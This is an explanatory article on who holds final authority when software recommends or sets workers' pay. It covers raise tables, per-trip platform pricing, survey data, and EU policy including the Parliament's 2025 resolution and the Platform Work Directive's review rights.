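# Human final authority in algorithmic wage-setting

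## How software sets pay and where a person can intervene

Algorithmic wage-setting is the use of software to calculate, recommend or fix a worker's pay, whether or not the software uses artificial intelligence. It covers both a table that gives a head of department a suggested raise of 4 per cent for an employee and an app that offers a driver a price for one trip and withdraws it a few seconds later. Employers used pay formulas long before AI, but formulas can now draw on more data about each worker, and on some platforms nobody sees the figure before the worker does.

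The dispute is about final authority, meaning the power to set the pay that takes effect and to reject what the software proposes. Some people want a person to make every pay decision. Others would let software decide and bring in a person when a worker complains. A third group thinks the choice of data and goals matters far more than who approves the result.

An advisory system proposes a pay figure that takes effect only when a person adopts it, while a decision-making system sets pay without anyone's approval. A person can still intervene afterwards through human review, which re-examines a pay decision already in force, usually because the worker contests it. How these definitions apply in practice depends a good deal on screens, deadlines, default settings and the kind of pay at stake.

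### Four kinds of pay decision

Software that recommends a starting salary relies mostly on pay policy and market rates, because the worker has no record with the employer yet. Syndio, which sells pay-equity software, released an AI agent in October 2025 that recommends a salary offer for each candidate and explains it to the hiring manager, according to Idaho Business Review's *Can you trust AI with your next pay raise?* (2026). A low offer also makes later raises smaller, because they are usually a percentage of current pay.

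Software used to decide raises and bonuses can draw on an employee's history. Fortune (2023) reported that IBM's software uses past ratings, skills, training and length of employment to identify who qualifies for a raise or promotion, then sends the result to managers to cross-check. A manager can ask why somebody is missing from the list. Bonuses can also depend on software that never produces a pay figure. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) interviewed union representatives from eight British call centres where software analyses the sentiment of calls. The representatives said that sentiment-related scores could move the variable part of pay by up to 40 per cent. Whoever controls the scores in these call centres therefore controls much of the bonus, even if a manager approves it.

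Under dynamic pay, software prices individual jobs many times a day, recalculating the rate from current conditions. Older systems paid a fixed rate per hour, mile or task. Uber's pay system is the best-known example of dynamic pay.

A deduction or penalty lowers pay without changing the pay rate. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), a policy memo from a US research organisation, describes timekeeping and payroll programs that edit recorded hours, make automatic deductions and flag workers as eligible or ineligible for a premium. For example, a program might subtract half an hour for lunch from every shift, even when the worker had no lunch. This rule lowers the worker's pay, though few employers would call it wage-setting.

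### A raise, from objective to appeal

The memo traces worker data through four stages: tools capture it, HR and payroll systems combine it, rules or models act on it, and payroll issues the payment. To examine human authority, it helps to add the choice of objective at the start and the appeal at the end. The following example uses invented numbers, but its procedures come from real handbooks and software guides.

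An employee earns 60,000 in a pay range with a midpoint of 66,667. Pay specialists divide the salary by the midpoint to get the compa-ratio, here 0.90, which means the employee earns 10 per cent less than what the employer treats as the going rate. A raise table, or merit matrix, lists a proposed raise for each combination of performance rating and compa-ratio. This employee's proposed raise is 4 per cent, or 2,400 a year, which would bring the salary to 62,400 and the ratio to about 0.94.

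**Objective.** Before any of this, somebody senior has decided how much money to spend and for what purpose. Marshall University's *Performance-Based Compensation* describes a table that can give larger raises to people further below the midpoint, so it pulls salaries towards the market as well as rewarding performance. SHRM's *Bringing Artificial Intelligence into Pay Decisions* reports that IBM has tied raises more closely to skills whose market value rises and falls. IBM has also used software to keep staff from leaving. Diane Gherson, then its head of human resources, told Fortune (2019) that the data at one point showed a 10 per cent raise for a certain group cutting their "flight risk" by 90 per cent. An employer with that aim directs money to people who are likely to leave, who may not be those with the best ratings. With the same data and the same manager, a different objective could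 change our employee's 4 per cent to 0 or 10.

**Data.** The manager supplies the rating and so influences the raise before the software proposes one. Human resources staff supply the midpoint, usually from market surveys, and a small change in it can affect the raise. If a different survey put the midpoint at 63,000, the employee's ratio would be 0.95. Under the bands in the UM System's *Merit Handbook*, an older guide for supervisors at the University of Missouri, an outstanding employee below 0.94 is eligible for a bigger raise than one between 0.95 and 1.05. The choice of survey could therefore reduce the employee's raise without anyone having looked at the employee's case.

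**Model.** In a raise table, the model is the contents of the cells, which an administrator fills in. In *Merit matrix*, a manual from the vendor HealthcareSource, administrators build the table on a configuration page separate from the manager's worksheet. When a machine-learning model replaces the table, people choose the training data and the quantity to predict instead of filling in cells, and they can test the output before using it.

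**Proposed figure.** The 4 per cent now reaches the manager, and how it appears depends on the system. HealthcareSource's product shows it on the worksheet as a guideline for setting the raise. The University of San Francisco pre-fills the raise field with 0 per cent for all employees, so the manager must enter a figure for anyone to get a raise. HR Performance Solutions' *Calculating Merit Increases* describes software that computes the raises itself and puts them in a table for adjustment. A checkbox in that software, ticked by default, preserves the adjustments and notes that appraisers have entered. If an administrator unticks it, every recalculation deletes them.

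**Approval.** The manager accepts the 4 per cent raise or overrides it, for example by entering 5 per cent and a reason. The worksheet in Boston University's *Instructions for Manager Recommendation for Merit Increase for L2324 Employees* has a notes field for remarks such as why a raise exceeds the guideline. The software enforces some limits and only warns about others. In Boston University's *How to Recommend Merit* (2019), a yellow icon marks a problem the manager may ignore and a red icon marks a hard stop. Texas A&M University System's *Entering Merit Awards* explains that an error blocks the process if a manager gives a raise to somebody rated "Does Not Meet Expectations". To give that person a raise, the manager would have to change the rating first.

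Even when the software lets a manager change a raise, the manager may not make the final decision. Under Brandeis University's *Staff Salary Merit Increases* (2025), managers cannot exceed their budget or edit a raise after submitting it, but the next manager up can change it. At the University of Missouri, executives compare proposals across departments before anyone tells the employee. Our manager's 5 per cent is therefore a proposal to other people, as the table's 4 per cent was to the manager. One approval can also cover many raises. Texas A&M warns managers not to press "Submit" too early, because one click submits the raises for their direct reports and for every unit below them.

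**Payment.** At the Texas A&M University System, designated staff run reports to check the awards, give final approval and release statements to employees. This is the last easy chance to catch a typing error. Afterwards the payslip will show only 62,400 a year (or the monthly share of it), not how the figure was set. So the Federation of American Scientists wants auditors to see a "decision trail" that records the data sources, the rule applied, what changed, and who made or approved the change.

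An employee who thinks a 4 per cent raise is too low can appeal to the manager. Under the Missouri handbook, the manager checks whether the assessment was complete, accurate and free from bias, corrects it if necessary, and otherwise refers the employee to the next-level manager or human resources. Managers must also never compare one employee's raise with another's. This protects colleagues' privacy, but it means the employee has to argue for a higher raise without knowing what colleagues received.

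### A price for one trip

In another example, again with invented numbers, a ride-hailing platform charges a customer 24 for a trip. It offers the trip to one driver at 13.10 and to another at 12.40, and each has a few seconds to accept. The platform would keep 10.90 if the first driver accepts and 11.60 if the second does, and it pays its own costs out of that.

The same seven steps happen here, but closer together. Executives choose the objective, which might be short waiting times, a target margin or enough drivers on the road at night. Engineers choose the data and build the model. The software then offers the driver a figure that no one at the platform has looked at, and if the driver accepts, that figure becomes the pay for the trip. The driver can accept or refuse the offer but cannot change it, for example from 12.40 to 13.10, and so does not have final authority over it.

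The gap of 0.70 may exist because the better-paid driver is further from the customer and has to drive longer to the pickup. It may also exist because the software has learned from past behaviour that the other driver tends to accept low offers. The second case would be individualised pay, meaning pay that differs between workers doing similar work because the software uses data about each of them. Most drivers would presumably consider the first reason fair and the second outrageous, but the offers look the same in both cases, so a driver who sees only one screen cannot tell which reason applies.

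Although each loss looks too small to review, a driver who loses 0.70 on each of 15 trips a day, five days a week for 48 weeks, loses 2,520 in a year, slightly more than the whole raise in the office example. A manager could reasonably spend twenty minutes reviewing that raise, but spending twenty minutes on each of the driver's 3,600 trips would take 1,200 hours. For people to control this kind of pay, they will mostly have to act before the offer, by setting objectives, permitted data and minimum rates, or afterwards, by looking at patterns across many trips as well as single complaints.

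### Four arrangements

If an employer's raise field starts at zero, the employee gets no raise until the manager enters one, so the software's 4 per cent is only advice. If the 4 per cent is already in the field and goes to payroll at the deadline, it takes effect even if the manager does nothing. The driver's 12.40 takes effect without anyone at the platform acting, and the only remaining question is whether a person will re-examine it later.

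| Arrangement | If nobody acts | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The software's figure has no effect | Adopt it, change it or ignore it |
| Default that stands unless overridden | The software's figure takes effect at a deadline | Replace it before the deadline |
| Automatic decision with later review | The software's figure takes effect at once | Re-examine it afterwards and correct it |
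| Automatic decision without review | The software's figure takes effect at once and stays | Change the objective, data or limits for future figures |

Default pay figures are hard to classify. If the figure takes effect without anyone's approval, the software is a decision-making system, even if managers had the chance to intervene. If a manager must click "Submit" first, it is an advisory system, though a manager who submits forty pre-filled raises with one click may have given them no more thought than one who let the deadline pass. Courts and regulators have their own tests for when such involvement counts as human.

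The type of software also does not determine which arrangement applies. Pannini and Benassi found call centres where employees could ask a manager to review a badly scored call, and others where reviews were hard to get. Workers appeared to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge a score. This evidence, gathered largely through union representatives, concerns perceived fairness and does not show whether the managers' corrections were right. The researchers also found that many managers had a limited understanding of how the scoring worked, which must restrict what a review can achieve.

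### Who could hold final authority

The person expected to intervene is usually the line manager. Gherson said in 2019 that IBM's managers "still have the last word", arguing that they have information about their staff that the algorithms lack. A manager may know, for example, that an employee with an unremarkable rating spent half the year covering for a sick colleague. Gherson also reported that managers who rejected the software's advice on raises lost staff at twice the rate of those who took it. The advice may have been good, or the managers who rejected it may already have been worse at keeping staff.

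Executives have a stronger claim to final authority than the approval screen alone would give them, because they choose the objective and the budget, and in some organisations they can also change individual raises. But their authority covers thousands of figures at once, and they know almost nothing about any particular one.

Vendors seldom claim authority over pay. A manager at Workday, whose software many large employers use for pay, told Idaho Business Review that the company believes a person should have the final say and remain accountable. But vendors design the defaults and the hard stops, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that outside firms also feed scores about workers' reliability into workplace tools. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that employers should stay responsible for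 software they buy and that vendors should also answer for its flaws.

Workers could have more than the power to say no. A platform could let drivers name a minimum price, and a contract could suspend a disputed deduction until the worker agrees to it or a reviewer rules on it. Unions could bargain over the raise table, the data or the objective, but they are often consulted late. In many of the workplaces that Pannini and Benassi studied, consultation began only after management had decided to adopt the software.

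Wherever there is a minimum wage, the state already has some final authority over pay, because no manager or model can lawfully go below it. Pay software can include such a rule. Workday's manual describes a checkbox that makes a raise plan subject to statutory increases, so that workers in the plan get at least a minimum raise. Legislators could go further and forbid the use of certain data or certain kinds of deduction, but someone else would still have to set the amount.

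### How common the software is

There are good figures on algorithmic management, the use of software to do or support a manager's work, but far fewer on pay specifically. The main international source is an OECD survey, reported in full in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). Mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in six countries answered it between June and August 2024, each for a workplace of 20 or more people, according to *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026).

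The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90 per cent of US firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. These figures are of little use for studying pay, because a firm that only has a shift-planning program counts as a user. The OECD's list of 15 uses does not include setting wages. The closest are rewarding good performance, for which 23 per cent of firms across all six countries had tools, and sanctioning poor performance, for which 14 per cent did.

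The averages hide a large gap between countries. Stan reports that 83 per cent of US firms use reward tools, against 13 per cent in the four European countries. For sanction tools, the shares are 67 per cent in the United States, 4 per cent in Europe and 1 per cent in Japan. A reward need not be money and a sanction can be a written warning, so these shares probably overstate how many firms use software to change pay through rewards and sanctions. But they may leave out raise tables, which a manager might not think of as algorithmic management. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution calling for new EU rules, notes that such functions are often part of older software that firms already have.

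In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers thought their tools improved their decisions, citing more information, greater speed and more autonomy. Yet nearly two-thirds of users had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong (28 per cent), followed by difficulty in following the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health (27 per cent each). These answers cover all the tools in the survey, including shift planners. Still, if more than a quarter of managers find accountability unclear at their own workplace, a rule that "the manager decides" will not by itself establish who is accountable for a wrong raise.

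Sixty-three per cent of firms also report consultation, but TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, points out that they mainly consult managers.

More recent figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick opinion poll for the European Commission, published on 14 October 2026. It covers small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies, but not the largest employers. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42 per cent use AI or algorithmic management and another 21 per cent plan to. The use closest to pay is monitoring performance and productivity, at 36 per cent. EUbusiness gives that figure as a share of all companies interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives it as a share of companies that use such systems, which would make it about 15 per cent of the total.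 Forty-nine per cent of companies do not trust these systems for decisions about staff.

In the published Eurobarometer figures, 90 per cent of companies say people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions are fully automated. These two figures bear most directly on final authority, but both rely on companies' own descriptions of what they do, and none of the published figures is specifically about pay. A firm could truthfully answer that people decide if its managers argue over every raise, but also if they click through forty pre-filled ones.

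## The view that a person must take every pay decision

Some people would allow only the first of the four arrangements, in which software gives advice. They would rule out both the pre-filled 4 per cent that goes to payroll at the deadline and the driver's 12.40.

*My Boss the Algorithm*, a research report by Patrick Briône that the British conciliation service Acas published in 2020, recommends that algorithms advise line managers without replacing them, and that a human manager always keep final responsibility for workplace decisions. The European Parliament wants a person to take any decision about a change in pay. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) calls for a "human in control principle". *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), from Finunions, the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, describes the same demand as people keeping decision-making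 authority over employment matters. These proposals overlap, but they would not all give the final decision to the same person.

### Why a person

Most workers live on their pay, and usually on a single wage, so they can't make up for a pay error elsewhere as a shop can when its software misprices items. The European Parliament groups changes in pay with hiring, dismissal, contract renewal and discipline, and supporters of this grouping could defend it on practical grounds. If the law required a person to make every dismissal decision but let software set raises, an employer could let the software freeze an unwanted employee's pay until the employee resigned, without any person having decided to remove them.

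Someone must also answer for the figure, because an employee who asks why the raise was 4 per cent deserves a reason. A manager who chose the figure can give one, while a manager who merely passed it on can at best describe how the software works. In an EU survey cited by ETUC, only 18 per cent of respondents said their employer had explained its digital tools in detail, and 6 per cent said they had access to the results of the automated analysis.

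One objection is that the law already makes the employer answerable. A worker paid less than the contract requires can sue the company without finding out who or what set the wage. But a small raise usually breaks no law. A court is unlikely to help an employee who expected 5 per cent and got 4, who instead needs to talk to somebody who can change the figure.

A person can also weigh facts that are missing from the data. Pannini and Benassi report that call-centre workers see their scores drop without explanation and fear penalties for their tone or accent. A supervisor who listens to a recorded call may hear that the customer was already shouting when it began.

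ETUC cites cases outside the workplace as evidence that software misses such things. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to assign A-level grades after the pandemic stopped the exams. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results and marked down many students, particularly disadvantaged ones, and teachers who knew them could not meaningfully intervene. In Serbia, social workers could not correct the data or override the software that decided on welfare benefits, and thousands of people lost benefits without a proper individual assessment.

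These cases show what a person on the spot might know, but they are weaker evidence that people would do better overall. When the government replaced Ofqual's grades with the teachers' own estimates, results rose far above those of earlier years. Having a person in the process also helps only if that person really decides. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, another of ETUC's cases, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2012 and 2019. The authority had plenty of staff, but they treated the software's output as decisive despite warnings.

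### The Parliament's resolution

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management. Normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament request a proposal. The resolution is not binding, so employers don't have to follow it and workers can't rely on it in court.

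An annex sets out what the law should contain. Under Recommendation 6, people would oversee every decision that software takes or supports, including decisions about shifts and tasks. But decisions about hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, discipline and "any changes in remuneration" should "always be taken by a human being" and then be open to human review. The European Parliament's press release on the committee stage, *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*, refers to "final decisions", so software could still advise. The committee had backed the text by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions.

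Overseers would need competence, training and authority, including authority to override automated decisions. A manager would lack that authority if the software had hard stops, such as a block on raises for employees with low ratings. Competence would presumably include knowing where the midpoint in a raise table comes from.

The European Parliament says that oversight must not be "merely a formalistic exercise" and mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But Recommendation 6 does not mention time, and a well-trained manager with full power to override may still have to approve forty raises by five o'clock. The main text asks for a "genuine capacity" to understand and intervene. A court might take that to include enough time, but an employer could easily read it otherwise.

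Workers would have a right to an explanation of decisions about their pay, spoken or written, within a reasonable time. Employers would have to consult workers' representatives before introducing or updating a system that directly affects pay. If a review found that a decision had infringed a worker's rights, the employer would owe adequate compensation and might have to change the system or stop using it. Recommendation 6 does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the manager who took the decision. Aloisi and De Stefano ask for independent review, which would be an improvement because managers may be reluctant to find fault with their own decisions.

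### What the unions want

ETUC has called for a directive on algorithmic systems at work since 2022, and repeated the call in *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*. Its latest demands, which its executive committee adopted on 28 January 2026, are in some ways stricter than the Parliament's. ETUC would prohibit using algorithmic systems for discipline and "performance-based sanctions", and strictly limit scoring that indirectly affects pay. Under Recommendation 6, an employer could cut a bonus because of a bad call score, provided a manager took the decision. ETUC's proposal might bar the employer from using the score for this at all.

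In other ways ETUC asks for less. Its general rule is that workers should not be subject to "solely automated decisions producing legal or significant effects", and one badly paid delivery is hardly significant by itself. ETUC also wants workers to be able to "challenge and overrule automated decisions". Taken literally, this would give workers, rather than managers, the final decision on cuts to their own pay. The detailed list of demands is more modest, with rights to check and revise algorithmic decisions and to request human review of significant ones. ETUC says that the principle of human command still "has to be defined".

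In the same list, ETUC demands protection for the rights of human decision makers. It does not elaborate, but managers would need protection if, for example, a company counted how often they rejected the software's advice and held it against them in their appraisals. They would then have little real authority to overrule the software.

### The Commission's answer and the employers' objections

The Commission replied on 10 March 2026 in a letter to the Parliament's president, according to the European Commission's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026). In the letter, quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026), the Commission repeated its commitment to respond with a legislative act, but only "pending the conclusions" of its consultation of unions and employers. It also stressed enforcement of existing rules and said it would consider "targeted complementary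 measures" where necessary. A parliamentary source called this "real doublespeak".

The planned law is the Quality Jobs Act, a package on working conditions that also covers extreme heat and subcontracting, among other subjects. In the first consultation, from December 2025 to January 2026, the Commission said that any action on algorithmic management would build on the principle of human in control, Agence Europe reported. The second consultation ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. In its announcement, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the European Commission promises to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and does not mention pay. "Human-centred" is a much looser standard than requiring a human to take the decision, and a platform could probably claim to meet it by adding a complaints button. Esther Lynch, ETUC's general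 secretary, complained that the Commission's consultation too often "shies away" from clear solutions, according to the union federation industriAll Europe.

At the start of December 2026 the Commission had not yet published its proposal, so there was no provision on pay to examine. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, a Commission executive vice-president, hoped for adoption in early December. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission had not even confirmed during the second consultation whether it would propose one directive or several. Whatever the Commission proposes, the Parliament and national governments will still have to agree on a text.

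The EU's power to legislate on pay is also limited. The Parliament bases its request partly on Article 153 of the treaty, which covers working conditions but excludes pay. In its November 2025 judgment on the minimum wage directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that this exclusion prevents EU law from interfering directly in setting pay. A rule about who takes pay decisions leaves the amount to the employer, so it may well be lawful, but opponents could cite the exclusion against it.

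Employers have mostly objected to the Quality Jobs Act as a whole, and their arguments about the amount of regulation hardly address who should decide a raise. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' organisation, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness, according to Pape's *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the Parliament. Agence Europe's *Quality jobs* reports that BusinessEurope and ETUC disagree about whether new legislation is needed. SGI Europe's *First phase consultation of social partners under Article 154 TFEU* (2026), a reply for employers in services such as water, health care and education, begins by stressing their public service obligations.

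Andrzej Buła, the Polish member who steered the resolution through the European Parliament, tried to reassure employers in the committee's press release. He said they would keep "the full right to choose the systems they use" and face no reporting or administrative burdens. This is hard to believe, because the annex would require employers to inform workers in writing, consult on pay systems, train the overseers and have a person take every decision on a pay change.

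The rule would cost most where one employer frequently changes the pay of thousands of people by small amounts. The European Parliament worries about small and medium-sized firms, 64 per cent of which, it notes, consider regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens their biggest problem. Very small firms might bear less of the cost than politicians expect, because the owner of a bakery with nine employees, for example, probably decides every raise already.

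### Is each new price a change in pay?

The resolution does not define "changes in remuneration". A starting salary, for instance, is not a change, because the candidate had no previous pay from this employer. If software set the salary and a person decided only whether to hire, the employer could claim to have followed the rule. Defenders of the rule could reply that a decision to hire somebody includes the terms, which seems right, but this is not in the text.

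A raise of zero causes a similar problem, because pay has not changed and so perhaps nobody had to decide anything. Here the defenders have a better reply, because the law's text covers decisions "concerning" changes in pay, and refusing a raise is such a decision. Otherwise only a person could grant a raise, but software could refuse one, which would be perverse.

The rule is harder to apply to work that software prices one task at a time. Suppose a firm pays its couriers 4.10 for one delivery and 3.80 for the next. The firm could say that it has not changed anyone's pay, because each delivery is new work with its own price, and let software go on setting all the prices. The rule would then stop software from giving a salaried accountant a 4 per cent raise, yet do nothing for couriers whose whole income depends on software. It would also give employers a reason to replace salaries with payment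 per task.

If paying 3.80 for one delivery after 4.10 for the last counts as a change, a person must decide the pay for every delivery. For a courier who makes 6,000 deliveries a year, spending ten seconds on each decision would take about 17 hours. The firm could pay someone for that time, but the person would only be pressing a button. Spending a minute on each would take 100 hours, and a minute is still too short to investigate anything and rather long to keep a customer waiting.

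The European Parliament gives defenders of this view some help with software that prices each job. It takes its definition of algorithmic management from the Platform Work Directive, which counts the pricing of individual assignments among decisions about earnings, so the claim that setting a new price is not a pay decision looks weak. The Parliament also limits the proposed law to workers as EU labour law defines them. That limit makes the rule easier to apply but less useful, because it would exclude genuinely self-employed drivers and, with them, a large share of the pay that software sets job by job.

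Defenders could also argue, more boldly, that a firm that cannot find people to decide all its prices should not pay its employees that way. Neither the Parliament, ETUC nor the Acas report makes this argument. The firm could pay by the hour, or publish a rate per kilometre that stays the same until a person changes it. The rule would then be, in effect, a ban on dynamic pay for employees, and its supporters ought to say so openly, because a ban has drawbacks. A firm that cannot raise its rates in a rainstorm may have too few couriers when demand is highest. It could offer a fixed supplement for bad weather, but then software would be applying a formula that somebody had approved months earlier.

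### Does approving a formula count?

Suppose that in January a manager approves a bad-weather supplement of 1.50 per delivery, and the software adds it to couriers' pay on a wet day in March. Did a person decide the pay for that day?

The view that a person must take every pay decision depends on whether approving a rule counts as taking each decision the rule produces. If it never does, the view rules out many arrangements that hardly anyone objects to. Public employers often use pay scales that give workers a raise for each year of service, and payroll software applies the raise without anyone considering the individual. Unions bargain for such scales partly because they keep managers from playing favourites. An increase in the minimum wage works in much the same way. But if approving a rule always counts, an executive who approves a machine-learning model once has taken every pay decision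 it later produces, and platforms would barely have to change anything to comply.

Under the European Parliament's resolution, approving a pay system probably does not count as taking the pay decisions that the system produces. Recommendation 4 requires consultation when a pay system is introduced or updated, and the resolution separately requires a person to decide changes in pay. If approving the system already counted as taking those decisions, the second requirement would add very little. The Acas report's recommendation is easier to reconcile with the view that approval is enough, because a manager can have final responsibility for figures they have never seen.

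Defenders of this view could say that a person has taken a pay decision only if they could foresee the result when they approved the rule or model. Someone who approves a pay step of 600 for each year of service has decided what people will earn, because they know what every employee will get and why, and anyone can check the sum. Someone who approves a model that offers drivers the lowest price it predicts they will accept knows neither the amounts nor the reasons for them, and so has only decided to use the software. Neither the Parliament nor ETUC proposes this test, but it would be easier to apply if employers documented each system's objectives, decision logic and data sources, as ETUC demands.

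Most raise tables would probably pass, but a bonus based on a call's sentiment score probably would not. Even if the formula were as simple as a fixed amount for every good call, nobody could foresee how the software would score a particular call.

Even a predictable pay formula satisfies only some of the reasons for wanting a person to decide. Its author can answer for it, and workers know in advance what they will earn. But a simple table misses facts outside the data, such as the shouting customer, just as a complicated model does. People who care most about such facts must want someone to look at each case, so they will find it hard to accept the pay scales that unions like.

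Supporters of this view could accept formulas for general increases but require a person to decide any raise, bonus or deduction that depends on an assessment of the individual. Many employers already do roughly this, giving everyone an annual increase and leaving merit raises to managers. For the couriers, software could apply a published tariff, including the supplement for rain, but could not use information about individual couriers to offer one less than another.

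## The view that software may decide if a person reviews contested pay

Supporters of automatic pay with safeguards would let software set each courier's price without a person approving it in advance. They would require the platform to explain how the software sets each price and to let a courier who disagrees get a person to re-examine the figure and correct it.

The EU lets software decide most platform pay if a person reviews contested decisions. It set this rule in the Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), which national governments had to turn into domestic law by 2 December 2026. The US state of Colorado and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, have since adopted rules with a similar right to review.

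### Why wait for a complaint

A hypothetical platform with 1,000 couriers who each make 6,000 deliveries a year would need nearly 60 full-time staff to approve all 6 million prices at a minute each. If staff instead reviewed only the prices couriers contested, and couriers contested one in 500, two or three people could spend twenty minutes on each complaint. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers may not keep up. But a reviewer with twenty minutes, unlike one with a single minute, has time to look at a map and call the restaurant.

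A reviewer can also learn things that nobody knew when the software set the price. For example, the courier may have waited fifteen minutes for the food or found the customer's gate locked. Someone who approved the price beforehand could not have taken either into account, so later review has this advantage over prior approval even if staff time costs nothing.

Pay errors are also easier to correct than some other mistakes. A platform that underpays a courier by 1.50 can add 1.50 to next week's pay, but if it wrongly suspends an account for a month, the courier may have missed the rent before anyone reviews the decision. The European Union makes roughly this distinction. In the directive's preamble, it reserves suspensions and similar decisions for people because of their "serious impact". For a refusal to pay, it requires only written reasons and a right to review.

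### What the directive requires

The directive's rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed people as well as employees, with one exception for reviews. They cover systems that "take or support" decisions about earnings, including the price of a single job, so a platform cannot avoid them by having an employee click to approve each price.

Under Article 9, the platform must tell couriers in writing that it uses such a system, what kinds of decision the system takes or supports, what data it uses, and what its main parameters are and how much each counts. It must also explain how a courier's own data or behaviour influences the result. If the software makes lower offers to couriers who rarely refuse, the platform should therefore disclose that their acceptance record matters. Couriers get a concise version of this information by their first working day, before any change that affects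 their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also request a detailed version, which workers' representatives must receive before the platform starts using the system. A platform could probably comply without publishing the formula itself, so a courier might know that distance matters most but be unable to calculate the price of a delivery.

Article 10 requires the platform to oversee the system and, at least every two years, to evaluate with workers' representatives how the system's individual decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. The platform must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing the job. Two years is a long interval for pay that changes by the minute, since a courier on the imagined platform would complete 12,000 deliveries in that time.

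Article 10 also requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the contract or account, and "any other decision of equivalent detriment". Ordinary pay is not listed. By contrast, the Parliament's 2025 resolution would let only people decide changes in employees' pay.

| Decision | Who may take it | Must the worker get written reasons by the day it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
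| Price of one delivery | Software | Probably not |
| Refusal to pay for finished work | Software, unless the harm is as serious as a suspension | Yes |
| New pay formula for a courier | Software, on the same condition | Probably, because pay is an essential part of the contract |
| Restriction, suspension or termination of the account | A person | Yes |

Some of these answers depend on interpretation. Article 11 lists refusal of payment among the decisions that need written reasons, but Article 10 does not list it among those that only a human may make, so the legislators presumably meant to let software refuse payment. But a platform that withheld a whole month's earnings could hardly deny that the harm was equivalent to a suspension. Article 11 also requires written reasons for any decision on "essential aspects" of the contract, and a courier's lawyer could argue that this covers every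 price. If a court agreed, the platform would have to send reasons with each delivery, though the article does not prevent software from writing them.

The preamble's definition of restricting an account is broad enough to include limiting a worker's access to jobs. Software may therefore offer a courier 3.80 for a delivery, but only a person may decide to stop offering the courier deliveries. A platform could try to get round this by offering an unwanted courier pay too low for anyone to accept. A court might well treat that as equivalent detriment, but the courier would first have to work out what was happening.

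### One underpaid courier

Suppose a courier works in a country that has adopted only the directive's minimum rules. Her contract entitles her to 2.50 per delivery plus 0.60 for each kilometre she rides. On 1 March the software plans a 2-kilometre route over a bridge that the city has just closed. She rides 4.5 kilometres to get round it, and the app pays her 3.70 instead of 5.20.

She notices a week later and asks for an explanation on 8 March. The platform must give one, orally or in writing, "without undue delay", though Article 11 sets no deadline in days. It must also give her access to a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and the reasons. On 10 March the contact person tells her that the software paid for 2 kilometres. She received no written reasons on the day of the delivery because the platform regards 3.70 as the full price and so does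 not think it refused her any pay.

On 11 March the courier asks for a review, which a representative could also have requested for her. The platform has two weeks, until 25 March, to send a precise and substantiated written reply. The decision seems to have infringed her rights, because the contract promised more. If it did, Article 11 requires the platform to correct it within two weeks of the decision, so the correction is due by 15 March, ten days before the reply. The preamble sets no deadline beyond correction without undue delay. A courier who complains on 16 March is probably still entitled to her 1.50, either as a late correction or as compensation, but national laws ought to settle this.

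Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its text only requires the platform to review the decision. A court would probably infer from the heading and the preamble that a person must do the review. It would find it harder to infer that the reviewer must be someone other than the person who defended the 3.70 on 10 March.

If the platform still refuses to pay, the courier has a right to impartial dispute resolution. A court can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information, and a union can support her case or bring it for her. Data protection authorities can also fine platforms for breaches of Articles 7 to 11, up to the limit in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority will impose the maximum over 1.50, but a platform that ignored thousands of such complaints would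 risk a substantial fine.

The exception is that Article 11 does not apply to "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation for people and firms that sell to consumers through an online intermediary. The earlier regulation's complaint rules take priority for them. A platform might argue that a self-employed courier is a business user because she sells deliveries to its customers. The courier would reply that she works for the platform, which sets the price and finds the customer. If she lost that argument, she would keep the right to disclosure under Article 9 but not the right to the review just described.

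### Four countries on time

Most couriers cannot yet use this procedure. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive by the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report that draws on EUobserver. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only three states, not including Lithuania.

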